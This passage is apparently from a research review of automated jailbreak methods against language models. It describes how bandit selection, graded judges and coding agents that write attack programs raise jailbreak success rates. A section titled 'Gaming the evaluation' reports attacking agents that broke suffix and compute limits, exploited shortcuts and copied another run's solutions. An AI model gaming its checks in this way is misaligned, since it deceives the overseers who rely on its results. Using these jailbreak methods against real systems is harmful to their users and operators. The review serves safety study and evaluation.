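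The rules described so far mostly keep one success rate per tool. A "contextual" bandit estimates success rates that depend on the situation, which might include the subject of the goal or the target's last reply. Suppose tool A works on 80% of requests about one subject and none about another, while tool B does the reverse. If the two subjects are equally common, a rule without context would estimate a 40% success rate for each tool. A contextual rule could learn which tool to use for each subject and succeed 80% of the time.

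But the contextual rule has more to learn from the same number of tries. In the test with unfamiliar subject areas, Shukla and colleagues' three contextual rules averaged 70%, 54% and 47%, all below the two simpler rules. The team does not know why, but suspects the cause is how it turned requests into numbers for the rules to use.

Context is more useful when the library is too large to keep a separate count for each option. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo et al., 2026) combines about 50,000 harmful requests with 13,000 short descriptions of jailbreak tactics, giving more than 600 million pairs. The program represents texts with similar meanings by similar numbers, so a result on one pair also informs its estimates for related pairs. On each try, a small neural network scores 500 random pairs using a form of Thompson sampling, and an attacker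 model turns the highest-scoring pair into a prompt. Over 10,000 tries against Llama-3-70B, 45% succeeded, compared with 9% when pairs were chosen at random.

The program chose the harmful requests as well as the tools, so some of that gain probably came from finding requests that the target was more likely to answer. Zymet and colleagues found that the program narrowed its choice of requests but used almost as wide a range of tactics as random selection did. In a separate test with the requests fixed, the method succeeded on 93% of HarmBench behaviours against the same target, but it could make up to 150 attempts at each.

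### Remembering strategies

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the target's last reply to choose which strategy to try next. When one attempt scores higher than another, a language model summarises what changed. The program stores this summary as a "strategy", together with the gain in score and a numerical representation of the target's reply to the weaker attempt. When the target later gives a similar reply, the program retrieves the strategies whose stored replies are closest and selects those with the largest gains. If all the gains are small, it prompts the attacker model to avoid those strategies and invent another.

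On HarmBench, AutoDAN-Turbo had an average success rate of 58% across eight targets, compared with 33% for the next-best method. It had already learned from five rounds on the same requests, although Liu and colleagues gave the other methods the same total number of iterations. Its success rate fell by less than four percentage points on requests from other datasets, so it had not merely memorised HarmBench.

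Ranking strategies by their gain doesn't account for how reliable they are. A strategy that raised the score by six points once, through luck, ranks above one that has raised it by four points many times.

MemoAttack, from *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), adds the missing counts. It runs a branching search similar to TAP's and stores attack patterns as "memory units", each with a name, a rationale, guidance and examples. Every unit has two Beta distributions, one for the chance that using it brings progress and one for the chance that it leads to final success. The program draws a value from each and calculates

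U = 0.55 × progress draw + 0.45 × success draw.

The two estimates are separate because a unit may be good at getting past a refusal but bad at getting a full answer. If one unit draws 0.8 for progress and 0.1 for success, its score is 0.49. Another that draws 0.3 and 0.6 scores 0.44, so the first ranks higher even though it rarely gets a full answer. MemoAttack then adjusts the scores for context, including how close the goal is to the unit's subject and how recently the program used the unit. The attacker model receives a shortlist, writes a prompt and reports which units it used. The program updates only those units' records with the result, so the records' accuracy depends on the attacker model's reports.

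The program can also modify an existing unit or create a new one. New units start on probation. The program promotes those that do well to regular use, rejects weak ones, and retires established units whose results decline. It occasionally retries retired units and can bring them back. In records covering 232 goals, it promoted 80 candidates and rejected 354. Of the 730 units that received credit for at least one use, 534 had been used only once, so the program had very little evidence about most of the units in its memory.

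Zhang and colleagues tested MemoAttack on three Chinese models, with 150 AdvBench goals per model and at most 80 attempts per goal. Prompts that the program discarded before they reached the target also counted as attempts. The strongest competitor on Qwen3.5 was AutoDAN-Turbo. On the other two models it was GAP, which extends TAP by reusing evidence from earlier attempts.

| Target | MemoAttack | Best competitor | TAP |
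|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% | 85% | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 97% | 87% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5 | 93% | 81% | 53% |

The margins over the best competitor are 10 to 12 points, and each is very unlikely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues then removed one component at a time on Qwen3.5. The averages below count every failed goal as 80 attempts.

| Version | Success rate | Mean attempts per goal |
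|---|---|---|
| Full MemoAttack | 93% | 16.6 |
| No new or modified units | 86% | 28.0 |
| No promotion or retirement | 82% | 31.8 |
| Units chosen at random | 79% | 37.5 |
| No memory | 72% | 40.7 |

A memory with random selection did only seven points better than no memory, and the selection rule added another 15. The evidence for choosing well is therefore stronger than the evidence for having a memory. But this comparison doesn't show that Thompson sampling was responsible, because the random version removed both the sampling and the adjustments for context. A greedy rule with the same adjustments might have done as well. The version without memory also beat TAP by 19 points with the same search limits, so almost half of MemoAttack's lead over TAP on this target came from something other than its memory and selection rule.

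In a longer run of 400 goals on Qwen3.5, the mean number of attempts per goal fell from 19.74 over the first 50 goals to 10.92 over the last 50. The drop is consistent with an improving memory, but there was no parallel run with the memory frozen, and the later goals may have been easier. AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates, so the program had probably already attempted goals similar to the last ones, and the same drop might not appear on a more varied set.

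Building MemoAttack's initial memory took 1,145 attempts before the run began. The version without memory needed about 24 more attempts per goal. At that rate, the memory would save as many attempts as it took to build after about 48 goals. An attacker with only a few goals would use more attempts building the memory than it saved.

### When learned preferences go stale

A developer can update a model at any time, leaving the attacker with records of the old version. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Experience-Driven Multi-Agent Optimization for Black-Box Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models* that existing attacks are sensitive to further refusal training and fail once the underlying model changes. Standard Thompson sampling adapts slowly to such a change because it weights old and new results equally.

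The longer a tool's record, the more slowly its estimated success rate falls after it stops working. Suppose a tool has succeeded on 60 of 100 tries, which gives Beta(61,41), and an update then blocks it completely. Another tool has a well-established success rate of 30%. The first tool's mean stays above 30% until it has failed 102 times in a row. If it had succeeded on only three of four tries before the update, its mean would have dropped below 30% after eight failures.

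One remedy is to give older results less weight. *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, a 2017 paper on discounted Thompson sampling, does this gradually and also widens the distributions of tools that the program has not used lately, so that it returns to them from time to time. If each new try multiplies the old counts by 0.95, the record never holds more than the equivalent of 20 tries. The estimated success rate of the tool that worked 60% of the time would then fall below 30% after 15 failures instead of 102. The drawback is that 20 tries are too few to reliably distinguish a tool that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% of the time, so the program keeps using queries to recheck them.

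MemoAttack's retirement rule is another form of forgetting, but Zhang and colleagues did not update any target during their tests. Removing the promotion and retirement rules lowered performance by 11 points even on an unchanging target, probably because weak units then competed with good ones. Shukla and colleagues also kept their targets fixed. Letting two of their contextual rules keep learning during the test added five or six points, which shows that more data helps, but not whether the rules could recover after a target is updated.

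The closest available evidence comes from moving learned preferences between models. Zymet and colleagues trained their selection network on one target and used it on another without further training. On the weaker Mistral-7B, attacks using preferences learned on Llama-3-70B succeeded 55.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% for preferences learned on Mistral-7B itself. On Llama-3-70B, attacks using preferences learned on Mistral-7B succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 45% for preferences learned on Llama-3-70B itself and 9% for random choice. Outdated preferences may therefore lose much of their value when the new target is harder to attack, but still be a better starting point than none.

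AutoDAN-Turbo's strategies seem to lose effectiveness more slowly. Liu and colleagues tested a library of 21 strategies learned on Llama-2-7B against six other models, first unchanged and then with further learning, which raised the success rate by at most five points. The strategies are general descriptions that the attacker model adapts to each goal, which may explain why they still worked on other models. However, all seven models date from 2023 and 2024, and an update aimed specifically at the strategies in the library could reduce their success rate more than a change of model.

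## How much does better feedback help?

Most of the selection rules in the previous section learn from plain successes and failures. Against a target that refuses almost everything, such results carry little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, one yes-or-no result provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is 1 bit when p = 0.5, but only 0.29 bits when p = 0.05 and 0.08 bits when p = 0.01. At 1%, a loop will usually collect dozens of identical failures before its first success, with no indication of which ones to build on.

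A graded score can distinguish those failures, because a reply that goes along with the request but offers only generalities scores higher than a flat refusal. Grading also helps prevent empty replies from being counted as successes. On the 0–5 scale in *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a reply that contains neither a refusal nor any usable content gets a low score.

Replacing a yes-or-no reward with a graded one seems to help only modestly. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares different rewards for an attacker that learns by reinforcement which action to take next. Against Qwen3-8B, the attacker succeeded 82% of the time with a yes-or-no reward and 88% with a 0–10 judge score, while the average number of turns to success fell from 3.10 to 2.45. With a reward that draws on attention patterns inside a model, it succeeded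 96% of the time and needed an average of 1.71 turns.

Graded feedback should matter most where successes are rare. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a study of prompt injection, found some support for this. On the easier of two targets, removing the model that supplied graded feedback lowered the success rate by only 2.5 percentage points. On the harder one, removing both that model and the reinforcement learning lowered it by 19 points, although some of that drop came from removing the reinforcement learning.

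### A score with no slope

A graded score helps only if it starts to rise before the attack succeeds. Zhao, Ben-Levi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models* that TAP's scores typically stayed at 1, the lowest value, and then jumped to 10 in a single step. If that pattern holds generally, TAP's rule of keeping the highest-scoring prompts provides almost no guidance, because nearly all the failed prompts tie.

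The published plot covers only two requests, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. The scale may also create part of the jump. Zhao and colleagues instructed their own judge to give a 1 to any reply containing any refusal and 2 to 10 to all others. A judge following those instructions cannot give credit for a partial answer that comes with a refusal.

Zhao and colleagues concluded that attackers should search widely instead of hill climbing. Their method prompts the attacker model to make each main attempt as different as possible from the earlier ones, then tries close variations of it. On HarmBench it succeeded on 87% of requests against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 30% for PAIR and 17% for TAP. Each method had at most 15 minutes per request, which hurt the slower ones.

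Later work suggests that how steadily an attacker's score rises depends on the defence as well as the scoring scale. Nasr and colleagues trained attackers by reinforcement learning, using scores that included the probability the target model gave to a chosen text. The score rose gradually against most defences, but against one the attacker found its first partial successes only midway through training and then refined them quickly.

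Where probabilities are available, they can guide an attack well. In *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (2025), a search guided by them raised the success rate from 8% to 100% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 28% to 56% on GPT-4.1 mini. The starting figures come from unoptimised prompts, so the rise includes the effect of extra tries. More detailed feedback does not always help. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), GCG did about as well against a Qwen model when a random signal replaced its gradient.

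### Diagnosing the reply

A single number, even a graded one, doesn't explain what is wrong with a reply. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, built an attack around a more detailed assessment. Their method, Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit (JSB), uses an evaluation model called Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers instead of writing out a verdict. One call covers four questions: whether the reply refuses or complies, how relevant it is to the request, how specific it is, and how complete. The score is

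m = P(engages) × S,

where P(engages) is the probability that the reply at least partly complies and S is its specificity, from 0 to 1. A reply that almost certainly complies (0.9) but is vague (0.33) scores 0.30. One that may be a refusal (0.5) but is quite specific (0.67) scores 0.34.

JSB runs six conversations with the attacker model in parallel and applies one of three rules after each reply:

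1. If the score is the conversation's best so far and the reply engages with the request, keep the approach and work on specificity or completeness, whichever is lower.
2. If not, switch to a strategy that this conversation has not tried.
3. If the conversation has tried every strategy and is still stuck, restart it from the best point that any of the six has reached.

The attacker model receives the target's reply, a score from 1 to 10, a one-sentence diagnosis and the next strategy. Despite its name, JSB is not a bandit method in the sense of the previous section, because its rules do not estimate how often each strategy works.

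With 10 queries per request, JSB averaged 89.8% success over ten settings (five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each tested on two sets of 100 requests). TAP averaged 79.8%, PAIR 68.8% and AutoDAN-Turbo 65.9%, all with the same attacker model. Jev guided JSB's search, but success was measured with the HarmBench classifier, and JSB also came first in every setting under the StrongREJECT evaluator. JSB's 89.8% therefore did not come merely from exploiting quirks of Jev, unless the HarmBench classifier shares them.

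The separate judge makes the success rate more credible, but it doesn't show that the diagnosis caused that success. The competing methods used their own scorers, strategies and search rules, and Tan and colleagues did not test JSB without the diagnosis. With only ten queries, JSB also has few chances to use feedback. If the six conversations take turns, JSB sends six of those queries before there is any feedback to act on, and the restart rule never applies.

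After five queries, JSB led the best competitor by 12, 13 and 14 points on three of the models. No conversation would have reached a second turn by then, so the diagnosis could not yet have influenced the prompts. After ten queries, when the diagnosis could have had an effect, the leads on those models were 10, 18 and 5 points, which is no larger on average. Part of the lead may come from the starting strategies, and part from Jev's role in choosing which prompt to submit, since each method submits only the one its own scorer ranks highest.

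Another test gives the diagnosis more support. When Tan and colleagues replaced the attacker model with the weaker Vicuna-13B, JSB's success rate on one target fell from 86% to 78%, while TAP's fell from 76% to 32%. Explicit instructions about what to fix may leave less for the attacker model to work out, although JSB's ready-made strategies could have the same effect.

JSB was less effective against three small closed models. It succeeded on 78% of requests against GPT-4.1-mini, 66% against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 19% against Claude Haiku 5.5. TAP was 11 points behind on GPT-4.1-mini and 4 points behind on the other two. With 100 requests, a 4-point gap could easily be chance. With 40 queries, JSB reached 31% on Claude Haiku 5.5 and TAP reached 25%.

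Tan and colleagues also used Jev as a filter that blocks any reply scoring 0.5 or more. On one open model, this cut JSB's success rate from 86% to 1%. That drop was almost guaranteed, because JSB searches for replies that Jev scores at 0.7 or more, and the filter blocks all of those. The filter also held the success rates of the other three attacks, which did not use Jev, to between 1% and 4%. None of the attacks was adapted to the filter.

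Two other studies did remove the more detailed feedback, with opposite results. *REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) classifies each refusal by the type of defence behind it and looks up strategies that might counter it. Without this analysis, the success rate stayed at 100% on GPT-4o-mini and fell from 98% to 94% on Llama-3.3-70B. With 50 requests per model, neither result is distinguishable from no effect, and success rates were so close to 100% without the analysis that it could add little.

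*MEEA* (2025) describes an attack that combines a judge's score with measures of toxicity and similarity in meaning. With the judge's score alone, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to 76% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 96% to 77% on GPT-4. Adding measures directly to the score may help more than explaining why an attempt failed, but the two attacks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

Adding a written diagnosis to the feedback can make results worse. *MoMHa* (2026) directly compares kinds of feedback, though for automatically improving the software around a language model rather than for jailbreaks. On a text-classification task, the search reached 41% accuracy with scores alone, 35% with scores and written summaries, and 57% with full records of each run. The summaries probably hurt accuracy because they left out which step had failed. JSB reduces this risk by passing on the target's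 full reply along with the diagnosis.

### Revising the scoring instructions

Another way to improve feedback is to change the judge's instructions as the attack proceeds. AMIS, the method in *Align to Misalign* (Koo, Kim and Kim, 2025), does this with one loop inside another. The inner loop works on one request at a time. It starts with ten prompts, keeps the five that score highest on a 1–10 scale, has the attacker model write five more, and repeats this five times. The outer loop checks how well the scores predicted success over all the requests, and a language model rewrites the scoring instructions. The whole process runs for five rounds.

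To measure how well the instructions work, AMIS compares each score s with a separate yes-or-no verdict on the same reply:

alignment = 100 × (1 − |s − s*| / 9),

where s* is 10 for a success and 1 for a failure. A successful reply with a score of 8 gets 78, and a failed one with a score of 5.5 gets 50. This measure penalises the scores that make a graded scale useful. Instructions get full marks only if they give every failure a 1 and every success a 10, which amounts to a yes-or-no verdict. Five rounds did not go that far, and the revised instructions that Koo and colleagues print still have intermediate grades.

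Koo and colleagues compared four sets of scoring instructions on 50 AdvBench requests, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the target. The StrongREJECT column gives the average score, from 0 to 1, of the best reply to each request.

| Scoring instructions | Success rate | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 80% | 0.41 |
| 0 to 5, from StrongREJECT | 68% | 0.17 |
| 1 to 10, from AutoDAN-Turbo | 86% | 0.28 |
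| 1 to 10, revised by AMIS | 88% | 0.42 |

The revised instructions did best, but only slightly. They succeeded on 44 requests, compared with 40 for the yes-or-no version, and the StrongREJECT scores were almost the same. The 0–5 scale did worse than no scale, so a graded score is not necessarily a better guide. The starting prompts mattered more than the scoring. With two other sets, AMIS succeeded on 52% and 90% of the requests.

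The gaps in the study's headline results are much larger. AMIS succeeded on 88% of requests against Claude 3.5 Haiku and 100% against Claude Sonnet 4, while the best competing methods reached 46% and 38%. Better scoring can explain only a small part of AMIS's lead on Haiku, because it reached 80% there with yes-or-no feedback.

In these results, the same model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the replies during the search, gave the yes-or-no verdicts that shaped the scoring instructions, and used the same yes-or-no instructions to produce the final success rate. AMIS also collects about 175 replies per request and counts a success if the judge accepts any of them. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of harmless replies could therefore report a false success on about 83% of requests if its errors were independent, and on fewer if they clustered on particular requests.

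Koo and colleagues checked for this by giving the judge model, GPT-4o-mini, HarmBench's instructions, which the search had not used. Success fell from 88% to 72% on Claude 3.5 Haiku and from 100% to 94% on Claude Sonnet 4. AMIS still led every competitor by at least 30 points on those models, and its StrongREJECT scores were also far higher. Its advantage therefore looks real, although the 88% is probably too high. Because the judge model stayed the same, the check could not reveal errors it makes under both sets of instructions.

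### Ordinary optimisers with a harmful objective

An attacker may not need a purpose-built method. DSPy, a public software framework, includes optimisers that improve prompts for ordinary tasks by searching for one that scores higher on a quality measure supplied by the user. In *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking*, Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues (2026) replaced the quality measure with a danger score from 0 to 1, which GPT-5.1 assigned to each reply. They ran three DSPy optimisers on 150 questions, half from HarmfulQA and half from JailbreakBench, two public sets of harmful requests.

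| Target | Mean danger before | MIPROv2 | GEPA | SIMBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

Every optimiser raised the score on every model, and SIMBA raised it most. Gemini had the smallest increase, but it started from a much higher score. The scores are averages, not success rates, so Claude's 0.35 could mean that about a third of the replies were fully dangerous, or that most were borderline.

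The optimisers rewrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message. Developers who use a model through its programming interface can usually set these instructions, but ordinary chatbot users cannot. The results therefore apply to an attacker with more access than those in most jailbreak studies.

GPT-5.1's scores served as both the objective and the final measurement, so the increases show that the optimisers raised those scores, not necessarily that the replies became more dangerous. Shamsi and colleagues read a random sample of 25 replies and agreed with the scores. This makes it unlikely that the largest increases are wholly spurious, but 25 replies spread over four models and several conditions are too few to show how much of each increase is real. The study shows that general-purpose optimisers can find jailbreaks, but it includes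 no comparison with a yes-or-no objective, so it doesn't measure how much the graded score contributed.

### Over-optimising the judge

Any search that maximises a judge's score will find both replies that fulfil the request and replies that the judge wrongly scores highly. When real successes are rarer, these mistakes make up a larger share of the accepted replies. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies, of which 10 fulfil the request. The judge accepts 9 of those 10, and wrongly accepts 2% of the other 990, or about 20. Only 9 of the 29 accepted replies are then real successes, even though the judge is right 98% of the time.

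*ATTCK-R* (2026) points out that errors during a search change its path as well as its final score. A loop that builds its next round on those 29 replies would take about two-thirds of its examples from errors, and might end up with text that the judge rates as dangerous but that is useless to anyone who wants to act on it. Correcting the verdicts afterwards cannot recover the attacks that a better judge would have led to.

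According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the first version of Rainbow Teaming, a system for generating varied attack prompts, used a reward model to decide which prompts to keep. The search found prompts that the reward model scored highly but that did not jailbreak the target. The researchers switched to a judge that compares two candidates instead of scoring each one alone, which was harder to exploit.

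The distortion can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which concerns self-improving agents rather than jailbreaks, describes a change with no real content that happened to suit the judge's phrasing and raised the measured pass rate from 23% to 80%.

For jailbreaks, the most direct evidence comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), in which people rated the harmfulness of replies from different stages of several attacks. They rated only replies that an automatic judge had already accepted. People rated later replies about as harmful as earlier ones, but the ratings don't show whether the attacks produced more accepted replies as optimisation went on.

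In JSB, Tan and colleagues varied the Jev score at which the search stops and found that a higher threshold helped only up to a point. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 increased success, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, from 87.8% to 90.6%, and raised the average number of queries from 8.9 to 13.0. Raising it to 0.9 increased the average to 22.3 queries with no further gain in success. If they had relied on Jev's scores alone, the last step would have looked like an improvement, because those scores would have kept rising.

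Varying the scorer may also make it harder to exploit. In early experiments for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), researchers trained an attacker on a single goal with one automatic detector as the reward, and the attacker often learned to trigger the detector with simple attacks. When they trained on many goals, each with its own scoring instructions for a language-model judge, they found no significant cases of such exploitation. The wider range of goals may have helped as much as the varied instructions, since a trick that satisfies the judge on one goal is less likely to work on another.

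## What changes when the attacker can write and run code?

Most of the loops described so far follow a procedure that people wrote in advance, and they change only the prompt or the choice of stored attack. TAP, for example, always branches, prunes and branches again, even when that works poorly against the target. A coding agent, which is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the results, can change the procedure itself. Its search produces an attack program instead of a prompt. The program takes any harmful request, exchanges messages with the target, calls other models if needed, and returns the target's final reply.

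A program can express plans that a single prompt can't. Given tools A, B and C, a program might apply A first, switch to B if the target refuses, apply C if the reply is vague, and start over after three failures. If the agent finds that C works only after a partial answer, it can rewrite only that branch. h4rm3l already searched over programs, but mostly over chains of text alterations. Coding agents work in ordinary languages such as Python, and can also change how an attack searches, branches and stores information.

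An attacker who searches over programs can reuse a good one on any number of requests, but has to test it on many requests to know that it is good. Suppose one program succeeds on 50% of requests and another on 60%. If the attacker tests each on 10 requests, the better one will fail to score higher about 40% of the time. With 200 requests each, that falls to about 2%.

### How much freedom does the agent need?

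Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026), in *AutoRISE*, measured the effect of letting an attacking agent edit code. They ran the same coding agent against GPT-4.1 three times, starting each run from the same program with nine known techniques and varying only what the agent could change. In each of 30 cycles, the agent edited the program, a fixed scoring script ran it for five minutes, and the edit was kept only if the score rose.

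| What the agent could change | Mean success, cycles 18–30 | Best cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical settings | 46% | 55% |
| Settings and new prompt templates | 64% | 83% |
| Anything in the program | 79% | 85% |

Full access to the code gave the highest average, but its best cycle was only two points above the best cycle with templates. Full access seems to have sustained high success more than it raised the peak. The scoring may explain part of this, because success made up only 60% of the score and the rest rewarded variety, novelty and coverage. New templates soon came to resemble one another, so each improved the novelty score for only a cycle or two. An attacker who cared only about success could have stopped at the best cycle and gained little from full access. Each level was run only once, against one target, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

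Code access may matter more when the existing techniques fail. In another experiment, Gautam and colleagues gave the agent full access and tested it on two sets of targets. Against four moderately protected models, three of the nine starting techniques produced 90% of the successes. Against GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, the starting techniques stalled at 1% to 2%, and the agent added two procedures that then produced 97% of the successes. However, when the team retried 200 of the most severe prompts that had worked once in the second run, the prompts succeeded only 12% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 27% on o4-mini.

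### Claudini: an agent that writes optimisers

*Claudini*, which Panfilov, Romov and colleagues released in March 2026 and later revised, applies the approach to GCG-type white-box attacks. The agent writes the optimiser, the algorithm that searches for a suffix, and does not write any attack text itself.

Each optimiser tries to lower the "token-forcing loss", which is GCG's loss with any wanted text in place of the affirmative opening:

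L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where x is again the whole input, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the wanted tokens. The loss adds up how improbable the model finds each of them, given the input and the wanted tokens before it. If the wanted text has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is −ln(0.125), or about 2.1. It reaches zero only when the model is certain to produce the text.

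Panfilov and colleagues supplied the agent, in most experiments Claude Opus 4.6, with working versions of 33 earlier methods and their results. The agent then repeated four steps without waiting for a person:

1. Read the existing methods and their losses.
2. Write a new optimiser.
3. Submit it to a computing cluster, where a script tests it under a fixed compute budget.
4. Read the result and decide what to try next.

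Every new optimiser went into the library, so later versions could build on it. The budget limited arithmetic operations and the suffix length was fixed, so an optimiser could not do better simply by running longer or using more text. At the end, the team tested the optimisers on target texts the agent had never seen.

In the main run, the target text was ten random tokens and the input was only a 15-token suffix. Random text has no meaning for an optimiser to exploit, so a low loss should reflect a better search. The agent ran 100 experiments on three models of about 7 billion parameters and moved to the next model when progress stalled.

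For comparison, the team used Optuna, a standard program for tuning numerical settings, to run 100 trials on each of 25 earlier methods. On the first model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the agent's sixth version beat the best of those 2,500 trials. Version 82 reached a loss about ten times lower.

That factor of ten does not hold on other models. The table gives losses on unseen random texts, where lower is better. The middle column shows I-GCG, a descendant of GCG that had the lowest average loss of the earlier methods after tuning. The next column makes a harsher comparison by showing the best earlier method for each model, tuned or not.

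| Model | I-GCG, tuned | Best earlier method on that model | Agent's version 82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.24 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3.16 | 3.05 | 4.49 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.27 | 2.44 | 2.33 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.86 | 0.27 | 1.41 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.01 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 2.51 | – | 1.85 |

Version 82 has the better average, and it did well on Llama-3-8B, which the agent did not use during the run. But it lost to tuned I-GCG on Llama-2-7B, even though the agent had spent 44 of its 100 experiments on that model. The result is evidence that the agent found a better optimiser on average, but weaker evidence that the optimiser is better on any particular model.

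### From random tokens to a hardened model

Panfilov and colleagues then tried the optimisers on a task that the agent had not worked on. They attacked Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist prompt injection by treating part of its input as untrusted. They gave the model 50 ordinary instructions and put an optimised suffix in the untrusted part. An attack succeeded if the model produced one fixed word instead of following the instruction. The best agent-written optimisers succeeded on all 50, while the best tuned earlier method succeeded on 41 (82%). Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. On the 8-billion-parameter version, the agent's best optimiser had a success rate of 84%.

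Only the algorithm transferred here. The optimiser still needed the 70-billion-parameter model's weights, and it searched for new suffixes on that model with a larger compute budget. The result therefore does not show that an attack prepared on a small open model would work on a large closed one. Getting a model to produce one word is also much easier than getting a detailed harmful answer, although no judge is needed to recognise success.

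Panfilov and colleagues also ran the loop against a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens messages for harmful content. The best agent-written optimiser succeeded on 80% of 40 unseen requests, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

The size of these leads depends heavily on what the agent's methods are compared with. In an earlier abstract, Panfilov and colleagues reported success rates of 100% for the agent's methods against 56% for the best earlier method on Meta-SecAlign-70B, and 40% against at most 10% on the classifier. The agent's methods still led in the revised version, but the best earlier method scored 26 points higher than before on Meta-SecAlign-70B and at least 38 points higher on the classifier. In the revised paper, they warn that comparing a new attack with untuned older ones can exaggerate how much is new.

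### Mostly recombination

The agent came up with few new ideas. Panfilov and colleagues traced the ancestry of its optimisers and found that most of the progress came from merging parts of published methods and then tuning numerical settings. The agent produced version 82, a typical example, by merging two earlier versions built on the same published method and then trying dozens of variants that changed only numerical settings. In two separate runs against the safeguard classifier, the agent combined different published parts and arrived at quite different optimisers.

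The newer ideas were mostly ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as changing a few tokens at random after a set number of steps without improvement. Even these resemble standard techniques in other kinds of optimisation. The agent did much worse when it started with GCG alone instead of the full library.

Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the set-up discouraged invention because the agent could test an idea only by running a complete attack, while a human researcher would look at intermediate steps and drop bad ideas sooner. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. Recombination was still enough to beat methods that specialists had published over several years, which suggests that those methods contained useful parts that nobody had yet combined.

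### Gaming the evaluation

An agent that writes code can exploit a judge's mistakes, as a loop that only edits prompts can, but it can also interfere with the conditions of the test. In the first run against the safeguard classifier, this began at about version 95, once the agent had run out of legitimate improvements. It lengthened the suffix beyond the permitted limit, searched for lucky random starting points, and began new runs from the best suffix of the previous run, which carried over computation that the budget was supposed to limit. Eventually it tried swapping every pair of tokens. The loss on the training request fell sharply, but the changes did not help on unseen requests. The best result from that run, 75%, came from version 53, before the gaming started.

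Testing on unseen examples doesn't catch every shortcut. In a run with GPT-5.5 as the agent, the agent found one in only eight attempts. A 15-token suffix has room for the ten target tokens, so the search could start from a suffix that already contained them. This works for any target text, so it also worked on unseen ones, where the loss was 0.04, lower than version 82's 0.26. On Meta-SecAlign, however, the shortcut version did worse than the best tuned earlier method. The new set of random texts allowed the same shortcut as the old set, and only a change of task exposed it. Panfilov and colleagues told the agent to stop using the shortcut and left that version out of the main comparison.

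The team also had to intervene when a GPT-5.5 agent noticed another run competing for the same processors, looked up that run's solutions and tried to build on them. They stopped the agent's run and resumed it from an earlier point. The loop was mostly automatic, but its results depended on people reading the logs and recognising cheating.

Some of these problems are easy to prevent. AutoRISE keeps the scoring script in files that the agent is not supposed to edit and, in the restricted runs, checks that the agent changed only what it was allowed to. But file permissions would not have blocked the GPT-5.5 shortcut, because it broke none of the written rules.

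### RedDarwin: published attacks as editable programs

Claudini needs the target's weights, which rules out most commercial models. *RedDarwin*, from October 2026, needs only the target's replies. Its team converted 47 published jailbreaks, some of them single messages and others searches or whole conversations, into programs with a common interface. A coding agent running the Kimi K3 model then changed this population in three ways:

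- Revision keeps the central idea of one attack and changes the parts that seem to cause failures.
- Combination merges parts of two attacks into one procedure. The system favours parents whose earlier offspring did well, using the Beta sampling described above.
- Discovery produces a new attack without any assigned parent, although the agent can read the existing programs and past results.

After each change, the agent ran the program on 50 AdvBench requests against four development models: Qwen3.7-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.6-Luna. It read complete records of the successes and failures, diagnosed what had gone wrong, and edited the code again. A program joined the population only if its mean success rate was higher than that of its reference. The reference was the original attack for a revision, the parents for a combination, and related attacks already in the population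 for a discovery. The agent kept the records of what rejected programs had tried.

That record helped the agent reuse part of a combination that had been rejected for doing worse than its stronger parent. The agent included that part in two later combinations, and both did better than their parents. Evaluating only whole attacks would have discarded it.

The agent produced 72 candidates, of which 65 passed. Revision improved 44 of the 47 attacks and raised their mean attack success rate from 18.8% to 47.3%. Most revised attacks still succeeded on fewer than 20% of requests against GPT-5.6-Luna, so the other three models account for much of the average.

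Of RedDarwin's 15 combinations, 13 beat the stronger parent, and the average gain across all 15 was 10.7 percentage points. In Bugnot and colleagues' test, at most 14% of pairs beat both parents, but that test joined every pair in the same fixed way. RedDarwin's agent worked on a small number of pairs, reorganised the code, and kept editing after reading the failures. Together, the results suggest that good combinations are rare among arbitrary pairs, but that an agent can often build one if it is allowed to rewrite both parents.

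The ten discoveries averaged 83%, well above the revisions. This doesn't mean discovery is the better method, because revision had to start from all 47 old attacks, including many that no longer worked at all.

### Do the evolved attacks work elsewhere?

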